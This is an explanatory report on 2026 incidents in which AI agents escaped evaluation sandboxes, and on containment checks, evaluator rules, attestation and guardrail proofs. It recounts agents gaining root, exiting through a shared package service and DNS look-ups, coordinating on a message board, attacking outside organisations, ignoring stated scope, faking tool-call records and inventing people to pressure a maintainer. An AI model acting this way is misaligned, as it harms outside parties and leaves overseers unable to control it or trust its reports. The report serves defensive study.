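On July 9, two agents separately escaped their containers and gained root access to the virtual machines hosting them. One then tried to connect directly to the internet, and OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it. The controls did not cover the package service, which had its own internet connection, so the agent got out through that service. Under Lampson's transitivity rule, OpenAI had to either confine the service or trust it. In effect, OpenAI trusted a large piece of third-party software to withstand its most capable models.

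Removing what earlier agents had left behind was also harder than blocking a route. Some of the agents that took over the research cluster on July 19 ran on a different internal model. The July 19 agents recovered key material and code that earlier agents had left in the package service, and used them to regain administrator access. An operator who resets the sandboxes but keeps the shared service may therefore leave an intruder's tools available to the next run.

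In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Matthew Green (2026), a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, criticizes the response more harshly than OpenAI does. He calls the early July repair a band-aid and points out that OpenAI rebuilt the service without fixing a kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. OpenAI confirms that agents used a recently published kernel flaw on July 19. Several other flaws in the incident were previously unknown, but fixing this one was routine maintenance that was overdue.

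OpenAI has since required virtual machines for all these research workloads and removed the package service from them. High-risk workloads now have two independent layers of network control, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster.

The full extent of the activity is still uncertain. Green notes that outside investigators keep finding traces of agents on public websites. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, mention later discoveries, including OpenAI agents that used an old wiki to communicate.

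### Why hundreds of agents joined in

Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the new message board by July 13. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

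The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a secret string called a flag. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

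The figure doesn't prove that impossible tasks caused the attack, since an agent that solves its task also stops early and has less time to find a message board. OpenAI also found that agents using more reasoning effort were more likely to take part. But the agents' written reasoning supports the explanation that impossible tasks were a cause. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks, and many were already confident that their task was impossible.

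The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs, or roughly 270 to 360 tasks, cannot be broken through the specified weakness. That is well above 198. One possible reason is that OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent found the flag, so models may have found the flag in some of these tasks another way.

The attack on Hugging Face did harm without improving the agents' scores. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They had also read the published description of the test and mistakenly concluded that OpenAI's scorer would reject a flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues think they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

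Each agent had been told to use only the specified weakness and that it would fail if it used another. Stating the scope had been enough to keep agents within it in the ordinary coding tasks of Yang and colleagues, but the ExploitGym agents, faced with an impossible task, treated the limit as an obstacle. They also gave weight to one another's requests. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO". Some agents refused to take part, but more than 90% of the 533 active on the board during the attack quickly joined.

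Training had probably made this more likely. The internal model had trained during the weeks when the package service was open to misuse, and OpenAI found that the model probed infrastructure more over the course of one of the training runs that produced it. This probing sometimes led the model to solve a task and receive a reward. A flaw in a sandbox is therefore worse in training than in a single test, because the model can learn to look for such flaws.

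The agents also tampered with the record of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found faked tool results in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see, though the two statements may refer to different logs. The fakes that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, but they show that an operator can't fully trust a record of tool calls if an agent that breaks out of its container can reach the software that executes those calls.

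The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack, and they say they could not rule out that it had misled them. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded from the investigation how the behaviour arose in training and how well the company's safeguards worked. The counts of agents and messages are probably reliable because the investigators traced and sampled the underlying data, but the account of why the agents acted as they did is more tentative.

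### The safeguards that OpenAI had left out

The evaluations ran without reasoning monitors and also lacked several protections that OpenAI's customers get, including instructions to stay within bounds, classifiers for dangerous cyber activity, and auto-review.

Some of these omissions were unavoidable, since the classifiers are meant to block hacking and a test of hacking ability can't run with them on. But an evaluator can tell an agent which systems are off limits, or have a second model check the agent's tool calls, without making the intended task much harder.

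In an experiment after the incident, OpenAI gave a model the instructions and harness from one of its products and repeated the ExploitGym tasks. The model's tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task fell by up to a factor of 100. The company's two accounts differ on whether the product was ChatGPT or Codex, and the technical report calls the experiments preliminary. Even so, such a large reduction from changing the prompt and harness suggests that OpenAI had given up a lot of protection for little benefit.

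### An open connection at Irregular

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have had internet access. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, spread over six runs, in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. The tests came from Irregular, which builds cyber evaluations. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open.

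In all three incidents, the models got out of their environments without having to defeat a control. In the first, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's web address. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it in about an hour. In the third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real. Anthropic was able to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the incident.

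In July, the company judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't act as its developers intend. Claude had been told it was in a simulation, and in its written reasoning it usually treated the real systems as part of the exercise.

Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in transcripts its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after failing to abort its task. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those, finding the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is reassuring about the scale of the problem, but the review relied on automated searches, and an automated search had already missed one incident.

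Anthropic now thinks that Claude's reasoning was biased towards believing it was in a simulation, and that some of its actions were reckless. The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers restarted the Mythos 5 run from various points and changed what the model saw. When they made the environment look more real, Mythos 5 became more willing to acknowledge possible harm but continued the attack. It stopped only when the evidence that the environment was real was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop may have been luck, because it usually carried on when researchers reran that part. Opus 4.7, by contrast, attacked much less often when it saw hints that nobody had authorised the attack.

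The prompts for these tests never said which systems were in scope. A sentence or two specifying this might have prevented much of the damage in the Opus 4.7 incidents. The argument for blaming the model is stronger for Mythos 5.

These runs involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a live monitor would have had plenty of time to raise an alarm. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the incidents, the blocking monitors caught them reliably. But the retrospective monitors of the model's reasoning missed the Mythos 5 case, because they too accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation.

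### Internet access that AISI had allowed

In late July, AISI ran a hacking exercise and deliberately gave the agents internet access. They needed it to download tools, and AISI wanted to measure what the models could do under the conditions a skilled human attacker would have. AISI also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the exercise and took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations.

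Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. AISI warns against using these results to predict behaviour elsewhere, because the conditions were unusual and most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent.

One agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to accept the change, but the maintainer refused. The agent also sent harmful files to real people, one of whom became suspicious and opened the code in an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

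No agent tried to break out of its virtual machine or attack AISI's own systems. The virtual machines could not have prevented the incident, because the agents used a connection they were allowed to use. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had created. Agents at OpenAI had needed a shared package service to communicate, but agents with open internet access could use any public website.

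As at OpenAI, some tasks appeared to have no legitimate solution. AISI had set up some of the prompts wrongly, so going beyond the exercise appeared to be the agent's only way to succeed. These errors can't fully explain the overstepping, because it also happened in runs with correct instructions.

The actions began on July 25. On July 28, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through an anonymity network, and staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI had no monitoring dedicated to the exercise itself. It already used detailed network controls in all its other evaluations and is now adding them to evaluations like this one. It will also require evaluators to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default.

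### Whether better sandboxes would be enough

Green reports that in September OpenAI paused further reinforcement learning on its latest internal model after an agent reached an outside chatbot through the network's name look-up system.

Correct configuration would have prevented the incidents at Irregular. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the tests had been offline as intended. Correct configuration would have helped much less at OpenAI, where the main routes out were unknown flaws in permitted software, and not at all at AISI, where the open connection was deliberate.

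Removing every outbound path is a stronger remedy. An operator would load the necessary packages in advance and give the sandbox no connection to any machine that can reach the internet, directly or through another service. That would have kept the agents away from outside organisations in all three cases. But if the operator doesn't check that the tasks can still be completed, sealing the sandbox gives the agents a reason to look for a way out. OpenAI's agents first misused the package service when they couldn't reach files their tasks required.

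Physical separation means that no cable or radio link joins the test machines to any other network, which guards against software flaws that could reopen a path to the outside. Full separation is hard because the model usually runs on large shared servers and has to exchange text with the sandbox. It also wouldn't have stopped the message board or the takeover of the package service, which both happened inside OpenAI's own network. To prevent those, each run needs its own copy of any service it uses, or a shared one that no agent can alter.

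Many safety researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Anthropic's later assessment similarly argues that Claude should behave well even when the other layers of defence fail. Kapoor and Narayanan, who place themselves between the security and safety communities, say the safety community largely treats the incidents as an alignment crisis that will get worse as agents learn to reason covertly.

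Newer models behave better, but not reliably. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 misbehaved in about 30% of cases. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) tested Claude models on routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something useful just outside. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases. Simple measures, such as describing the sandbox's rules and giving the model a way to report weaknesses, reduced this rate by up to 96%.

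A 96% reduction from a third would leave about 1.3%. Siren's situations are designed to be tempting, so the rate in ordinary work should be lower. But OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, and one of them started the message board that 1,200 eventually used. If each agent had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing such a thing, and the agents acted independently, at least one in a group of 10,000 would almost certainly do it. Better alignment reduces the number of attempts, which makes every other control more effective, but at this scale it can't replace a closed network.

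These remedies suit tests, which an operator can seal, but Green is also concerned about agents that people use every day. He points out, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), that the notes in OpenAI's package service changed the behaviour of agents in separate sandboxes. Personal agents share email, chat and documents, so a malicious instruction could spread from one to the next like a computer worm. Green says OpenAI researchers have shown that models will pass on such instructions, though he knows of no case outside the laboratory.

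He has identified a real limit of sandboxing. An assistant that handles email has to read messages from strangers and send replies, and a stronger virtual machine doesn't change what those messages contain. Operators can still restrict what each agent may do after reading untrusted text, and remove shared channels that the work doesn't require. For example, if the developer's company runs many coding agents, it can fill their package mirror in advance and ensure that no agent's actions can change what the others find there.

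## Testing whether an environment is closed

Filling a package mirror in advance helps only if the mirror has no route to the internet. In the tests at Irregular, both companies believed the network was closed, but a single attempt to open an outside web page from inside the sandbox would have shown that it wasn't. Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the environment's configuration, and that it also needed a process to verify that a sandbox is sealed.

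### What a test adds to a setting

A line in a configuration file that turns off the network shows what its author intended. It takes effect only if the software reads the file, parses it correctly and supports the setting, and nothing overrides it later. Failures often produce no warning. Convective's *Is Your AI Agent Sandbox Enforced?* gives the example of Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant. In September 2026, GitHub released a tool that validates companies' Copilot settings, because malformed files and unsupported settings "can prevent policies from being enforced". Such a tool can't detect a valid file that permits too much, such as a custom Inspect configuration that gives the agent internet access because it leaves out the line disabling the network.

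A test starts a process inside the sandbox, with the same account and settings as the agent, and records what it can connect to and read. Roy and Narang, in *AI Agent Governance*, take this approach to Docker's own product. They limit an agent's access to the network, files, credentials and tools, and then test those limits. For the login repair under the filtered network policy, the developer could run tests like these:

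| Test from inside the sandbox | Expected result | What a different result would mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Connect to an outside server that she controls | Fails, and the server's log stays empty | Some route to the internet is open |
| Look up an outside name that isn't on the allowlist | Fails | Data could leave through name look-ups even if web connections fail |
| Download an approved package | Works | The agent will lack a library and may look for another source |
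| Upload a small file to the package registry | Fails | The proxy permits more than downloads |
| Search the files and environment settings for the database password | Finds nothing | Any process inside could use the password or leak it |

A failed connection from inside a sandbox is weak evidence on its own that the sandbox is closed, because the server might be down or the test program might be missing. The tester should run the same test from outside the sandbox, where it should succeed, and confirm that a download the sandbox is meant to allow works inside it. The server's log is better evidence than an error message, since a request can leave the sandbox even if the reply never gets back.

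Domain name look-ups need their own test because a test of web connections would miss them. An OpenAI agent used them to reach an outside chatbot in September. Tests run inside the sandbox also miss tools that run outside it, such as web search, so a tester would have to try each of those tools through the harness.

Showing that a sandbox contains no secrets is hard, because a tester can search only for secrets she knows about. In April 2026, AISI described an experiment with the agent OpenClaw in a sandbox on its own research platform. Initially the agent had no external network access apart from internal proxies that let it reach language models. AISI asked it to find out where it was running and why. The agent identified AISI from domain names in the network settings and in security certificates. It also inferred the operator's full name, worked out part of the cloud infrastructure and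 reconstructed a timeline of AISI's research. A search for known passwords would have missed all of this. The closed network made it harder for the agent to send the information out, but an agent that knows its surroundings is better able to attack them.

### Five kinds of check

Developers and government bodies have described several ways to check an environment, and connection tests are only one:

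- Reviewing the configuration in force means reading the final settings, after the software has combined all defaults and exceptions. AI models can help. In July 2026, AISI described an exercise in which its engineers used frontier models to look for misconfigurations in its research platform.
- Connection tests from inside show whether the restrictions work for the routes someone thought to try.
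- In a supervised escape test, a person or a model deliberately looks for a way out while staff watch.
- A solvability check confirms that an agent can complete the task without leaving the sandbox.
- Continuous checks during a run look for connections or behaviour that the earlier checks did not predict.

An operator can't safely rely on only one kind of check. At OpenAI, a basic connection test from an agent's container would probably have passed in July, because the network controls did block direct connections to the internet. Agents got out through the package service. A configuration review that listed every service the containers could reach, and everything those services could reach, would have exposed this route. The review would not have revealed the unknown flaws that agents used to get through, but OpenAI could have removed the route without knowing about them.

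The solvability check is a security measure because agents often look for other ways to finish when a target is offline or a task is impossible. The most convincing evidence that a task is solvable is a complete solution that someone has run inside the sealed sandbox, since one that works on the evaluator's laptop may depend on a download that the sandbox blocks.

Some tests include problems that nobody has solved, and an evaluator may have to rely on weaker evidence for these. In a hacking test, for example, the evaluator could plant the weakness and confirm that it is reachable. Targets can also fail during a run, so one check at the start may not be enough.

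In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use. The problems included broken tasks, misconfigurations, and rewards that a model could earn without doing the work. These were training environments, not cyber evaluations, but the figure suggests that broken tasks are common enough that evaluators should check whether a task can be solved even when they trust the people who wrote it.

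### Anthropic's rules for outside evaluators

The practices that Anthropic published in August 2026 are the most specific of the public requirements. They apply to organisations that test its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards, wherever those organisations use their own harnesses, sandboxes or agents. Customers who use a model with its safeguards on, such as Claude Fable 5, don't have to follow them. An evaluator has to work through several steps:

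1. Put the evaluation in a hardened sandbox with no internet access. The only outside connection should go to the service that runs the model, and the keys for that service should stay outside the sandbox. Verify this configuration before every evaluation.
2. Have the model that is about to be tested study the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses.
3. Tell the same model to try to escape, and to stop and report if it succeeds. Supervise this closely, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox.
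4. Confirm that each challenge is solvable in principle.
5. State in every prompt which targets, actions and network connections are in scope and which are not.
6. Monitor the run live, with a monitor that knows the scope and can end the run.

Evaluations that need internet access can still have it. Anthropic then works with the evaluator to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes outside its scope.

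It makes sense to use the model under test for the escape attempt, because a weaker model might miss a flaw that this one would find later. Anthropic wants evaluators to test at length beforehand, since an evaluation may run thousands of times and each run gives the model another chance. The second sandbox serves the same purpose as the outer virtual machine in AISI's escape tests. An evaluator should also discard the test environment before the real runs begin, or later agents might find whatever the first one left there.

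Under the fifth step, evaluators should write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The second wording is a claim about the environment that a configuration mistake can make false, while the first still makes sense if the model finds the connection open. The prompts at Irregular contained a false claim of this kind, and Anthropic thinks it may have contributed to Claude's mistaking real systems for part of the simulation.

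Anthropic follows these practices in its own tests and has resumed outside cyber evaluations under them. No law requires evaluators to accept them, but Anthropic can make acceptance a condition of access to its pre-release models. It does not say how it would confirm that an evaluator has done the checks. It is also preparing companion rules for partners who use Claude Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards.

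### How stated limits changed attempts to leave

Siren, an evaluation O'Rahilly and Kaviani published in November 2026, gives some idea of how much explicit limits help. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Siren's 26 deliberately weakened environments include containers and virtual machines, and that the newer Claude models reached outside them in 21% to 32% of scenarios.

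Reaching outside the environment was much more common than misusing what was inside it. *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Anthropic ran more than 1,700 scenarios, and that its latest models misused the credentials or files within reach in 0.6% to 1.6% of tests. The figure for Mythos 5 was 25.8%.

In *AI Agent Escapes Hit 32% Without Guardrails*, Cross (2026) reports that explicit guardrails reduced escape attempts by 68% to 96%. A 68% reduction would lower a rate of 32% only to about 10%. Some of the guardrails went beyond stating the rules, so the largest reductions may not come from stated limits alone.

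Cross also reports that the monitors in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 96% to 100% of the misuse cases when Anthropic replayed them. Anthropic had used Siren both to tune auto mode and to test it, so the monitors may block a smaller share of unfamiliar cases.

Anthropic now runs Siren on new Claude models before release. Siren measures how a model tends to behave when a sandbox has a gap. It doesn't test whether a particular sandbox has one, so a good score is no reason to skip the connection test.

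### What AISI changed, and its plans for standards

After its July incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on October 1, announced that it could resume most of its evaluation work. It had made three changes first, with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre:

- tighter controls on internet access
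- monitoring of evaluations in real time
- a reassessment of how it designs evaluations and their environments

In August it had promised that the monitoring would be able to block unauthorised activity, and that it would check that tasks were correctly designed and solvable, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

The changes match what went wrong in July. They are commitments about AISI's own work and don't bind anyone else. AISI describes the work it has finished so far as a first phase.

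On September 22, the British prime minister committed the UK to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI systems securely. According to AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the institute will work with developers and others on best practice that could later inform formal technical standards. AISI wants to contribute its expertise and is not seeking to impose requirements. One reason for the work is that risks now appear while developers are still building a model. A standard limited to finished products would therefore not cover the training runs and internal tests in which OpenAI's agents first misused the package service.

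### The Australian and American guidance

The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, published *Securing AI testing environments* in November 2026. It covers tests of AI models' hacking abilities and of their use in cyber defence, especially where an agent can run code or use credentials, or where the operator has reduced the model's safeguards. It is written mainly for senior leaders who authorise such tests, and does not cover production systems.

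The directorate advises organisations to begin with threat modelling, which means working out how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access. It also advises them to limit permissions, use short-lived credentials that staff can revoke quickly, rehearse the emergency shutdown, and confirm that operators can isolate a system or stop a test. After an incident or an evaluation, it recommends that they fix the weaknesses exposed and change later tests accordingly.

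Rehearsing the shutdown is a useful addition to boundary checks. A stop button, like a network rule, can fail without any visible sign, so an operator who has never tested it has no evidence that it works.

The directorate warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. Anthropic's advice about wording is consistent with this, since Anthropic requires a closed network as well as a clear instruction. OpenAI's agents on ExploitGym ignored an explicit limit when their tasks were impossible, which is a good reason to follow both recommendations.

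The practices from NIST, NSA and CISA are voluntary too. The agencies want operators to verify containment before agents resume work, and to design controls on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. Operators who test the controls by having AI systems attack them should do so only where an action outside the agreed scope could not harm critical systems.

The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that caused no incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. An open connection that a technician finds minutes before a run seems to qualify. Recording such cases would help an operator learn how often its settings are wrong, which it can't learn from incidents alone.

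The agencies also recommend independent outside auditors. An outsider is less likely to share the assumptions of the environment's builders. Anthropic and Irregular had both misunderstood the same connection, so a review by either company could have repeated the mistake. A tester who ignored the documentation and tried to connect would not have relied on either company's understanding. Johnson reports criticism that Anthropic and OpenAI rely too much on a few small research organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, instead of established security firms.

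### A claim no stronger than its weakest part

*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) proposes a way for evaluators to state what all these checks prove. The Fujitsu paper is mainly about robots and other physical systems, but its definitions also cover software agents. It defines an AI sandbox as a controlled environment for testing AI under bounded risk, with explicit means of isolation, monitoring, intervention and evidence collection, so an isolated container that records nothing would not qualify.

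A result from such a sandbox supports a claim about the system's use elsewhere only once its conditions are explicit. The right-hand column below applies their form to an invented hacking test:

| Part of the claim | Example |
| --- | --- |
| The sandbox | A virtual machine connected only to a local package mirror |
| The assumptions | The mirror has no route to the internet, and the tasks resemble those in the full evaluation |
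| The interventions | A monitor ends the run if it sees an outside connection |
| The measurement | The firewall's log, kept outside the virtual machine |
| The system tested | One version of a model with one harness |
| The property | The agent makes no connection to an outside host |
| The scenarios | 300 runs on a sample of the tasks |
| The uncertainty | A true escape rate of up to about 1% per run |
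| The wider claim it supports | The environment is ready for the full evaluation |

If an agent escaped in a fraction *p* of runs, the chance of seeing no escape in 300 independent runs would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so 300 runs without an escape can't rule out rates below that. In an evaluation with 10,000 runs, a 1% rate would mean about 100 escapes. The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, but the runs of OpenAI's agents were not independent once the agents could leave each other messages.

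Singh and colleagues group the assumptions under six dimensions. Fidelity is whether the sandbox reproduces the conditions that matter, and coverage is which situations and attacks the test included. Observability concerns what the operator could measure, and containment concerns which harms the sandbox would limit. Transfer concerns the reasons to expect the result to hold elsewhere, and governance includes who can audit the evidence. Under their weakest-link rule, the overall claim can be no stronger than the weakest dimension relevant to it.

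Suppose the virtual machine in the invented test is excellent, but the firewall loses some of its records. Observability is then the weakest dimension. The evaluator can report that the log shows no outside connection, but can't conclude that the agent made none, and stronger isolation would not recover the missing records. Averaging scores across the six groups would hide this problem, because a high score for containment could offset a low one for observability.

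The rule suits containment because an agent needs only one way out. But it depends on the evaluator choosing the relevant dimensions honestly, since leaving observability out would allow a stronger claim from the same tests. Several moderate weaknesses together may also justify a weaker claim than the cap allows.

### How a passed test goes out of date

Configuration drift is a gradual change in settings after someone has checked them. An engineer may open a connection to fix an urgent fault and forget to close it, or an update may restore a default setting. A shared service may gain an internet connection that no one reviewing the sandbox knows about. Anthropic automatically reviews changes to its infrastructure code before they take effect, and is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protection. Code review can't detect a change made by hand on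 a running machine, but a new connection test might.

How often to repeat a check depends on how long it takes. A scripted connection test takes seconds, so an operator can run it every time a new sandbox starts and refuse to launch the agent if it fails. A supervised escape test takes much longer, so it makes sense to repeat it when the model, the harness or the isolation software changes. Anthropic's rule of verifying the configuration before every evaluation is a reasonable minimum, but an evaluation can last for days, and settings can change in that time.

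A sandbox that contained one model in testing may not contain the next, even if every setting stays the same. AISI reports that, in one narrow set of tests, the length of the hacking tasks that leading models can complete on their own has been doubling every few months, and that the doubling has become faster.

Newer models can behave worse than their predecessors. In simulations that AISI reported in September, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models had. An operator therefore shouldn't assume that a new model won't exploit a known gap just because the previous model didn't.

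If the developer uses a vendor's cloud agent, she can have it run her connection tests and search for her credentials. A failed test would show a definite gap in containment, but passing tests would show only how one sandbox behaved in one session. She can't inspect the host, read the settings in force or confirm that tomorrow's session will use the same software.

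## Hardware attestation, signed records and formal proof

A vendor could send a developer documents or an audit report, but the developer would have to trust the vendor or its auditor. Some technical evidence requires less trust. A chip can sign a statement of which software a machine started, a vendor can keep a log in which later edits are detectable, and a mathematical proof can establish that a program will never do certain things.

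### Remote attestation step by step

Remote attestation uses hardware to give a distant party a signed report of which software a machine has started. The hardware is often a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that holds keys and measurements for a whole machine. It can also be a trusted execution environment, an area of memory that the processor isolates so that even the machine's operator cannot read it or alter it unnoticed. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) names Intel's TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP and Arm's CCA as prominent examples of these environments.

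The common vocabulary comes from Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published as RFC 9334. It is an informational document, not a formal internet standard. Its main roles would apply to the vendor's cloud agent like this:

| Role | What it does | In the developer's case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attester | Produces evidence about its own state | The vendor's server |
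| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's hardware and keys | The chip manufacturer |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the expected measurements | The vendor, or an auditor who has built the software from its source code |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence and issues a result | An independent service, or a program on her laptop |
| Relying party | Decides what to do with the result | The developer |

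Suppose the vendor runs the sandbox in a trusted execution environment. The check then has several steps:

1. The reference value provider calculates a hash of the approved sandbox software. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the software changes.
2. When the server starts the sandbox, the processor calculates the hash of what it actually loads. This is the measurement.
3. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
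4. The processor puts the measurement and the nonce into a report and signs it with a key protected by the hardware.
5. The verifier follows the certificate chain. One certificate vouches for the signing key, another vouches for the key that signed that certificate, and so on up to a root key that belongs to the manufacturer.
6. The verifier confirms that the nonce is the one it sent, and compares the measurement with the reference value.
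7. If everything matches, the developer uploads her project.

Step 6 would fail if the vendor had changed one line of the firewall settings in the measured software, and a report reused from last week would contain the wrong nonce.

A whole machine starts in layers, so its measurements have to cover each one. In the example that Birkholz and colleagues give, code in read-only memory measures the boot loader before running it, and the boot loader then measures the kernel. A TPM combines such measurements in a register that software can extend but cannot set freely:

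new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data. The final value depends on every component and the order in which they loaded. A malicious kernel cannot remove its own measurement, because the boot loader recorded it before the kernel started.

How much a developer learns from a matching hash depends on what the vendor publishes. If the vendor publishes only the hash, she learns that the server started the software the vendor named, but not what that software does. If the vendor also publishes the source code and a build process that always gives the same result, she or an auditor can read the code and calculate the hash independently.

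### Mistakes in the verifier

A verifier can skip a step without anyone noticing. Veraison is an open-source verifier built to the RFC 9334 roles. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (Sokolov, 2026) found that its two components for TPM reports checked the signature and the measurements but not the nonce. Anyone who had captured one good report could replay it later, and Veraison would approve the machine regardless of its current state.

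The mistake was easy to miss because Veraison copied the session's nonce into its own result, which made it look as if Veraison had checked the nonce. The three components that Sokolov examined for other kinds of hardware did compare the nonce. Sokolov wrote a fix for one of the TPM components and replayed the same report, which Veraison then rejected. He reported the mistake to the project on June 28, 2026. A change that a maintainer approved in July makes the nonce available for comparison but does not include Sokolov's rule for comparing it.

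Verifiers also have to read complicated data from machines they don't yet trust. Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *TrustMee*, point out that existing verifiers do this with a separate plug-in for each kind of hardware, and that a bug in one plug-in can compromise the results for all of them. TrustMee runs this code in a WebAssembly sandbox. The machine being checked can supply the code itself, so the verifier can't simply trust it. The verifier puts the code's hash in the result, and the relying party decides whether to trust that code.

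TrustMee can also make an attestation more informative. Kata Containers can tie each virtual machine to a policy that lists the permitted container images and commands, and the debug settings. An existing verifier, Trustee, reports only the hash of that policy, but TrustMee reports the settings themselves. With this result, the developer could check some of the vendor's containment settings without recalculating a hash.

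### Which side of the boundary the report covers

A trusted execution environment protects the code inside it from the host, while a sandbox protects the host and the outside world from the code inside. An attestation report on what runs inside the environment therefore does not cover the controls outside the guest, which are the most reliable ones.

To show that the agent's network access is limited, the vendor would have to attest the hypervisor and the filtering proxy as well. RFC 9334 provides for this with a "composite device", in which several parts each produce evidence and a lead attester collects it and sends it to the verifier. The lead attester also reports how the parts are connected, because an approved proxy doesn't limit access if the sandbox has a second connection that bypasses it.

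A boundary that keeps the host out also keeps out the operator's security software, as with Cowork's virtual machine. The vendor therefore has to build any logs it needs into the measured software.

### Proof-of-Guardrail

A guardrail is a program that checks an agent's messages or tool calls and blocks some of them. A company that offers an agent online can falsely claim to use one. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, March 2026) proposes a way for the company to prove that a guardrail ran while keeping the rest of its agent private.

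The company puts a public wrapper program in a trusted execution environment. The wrapper contains the guardrail and its settings, and all the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls have to go through the wrapper. The hardware measures the wrapper before the wrapper loads the company's private agent, which the measurement does not include.

The wrapper hashes each user input together with the agent's response. The environment then signs a report containing this hash and the wrapper's measurement. The user can check that the wrapper matches the public source code and that the report belongs to that input and response. If the company changes the response afterwards, the hash no longer matches.

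Jin and colleagues tested the design with an OpenClaw agent on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a byte of the report in 100 and the response in 100, and verification detected every change. The trials did not include an attack on the enclave itself.

| Work | Ordinary server | Enclave | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety check with Llama Guard 3 | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
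| Response in the safety test | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
| Fact check with Loki | 16.0 s | 20.4 s | 28% |
| Response in the fact-checking test | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |

Jin and colleagues give the average increase as 34%, though these four figures average 30%. Each report took another 98 ms to produce and 5 ms to verify. The server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as a small ordinary one that could run the same agent ($0.0104), mainly because the enclave needs enough memory to hold its whole system. The difference is still only 18 cents an hour.

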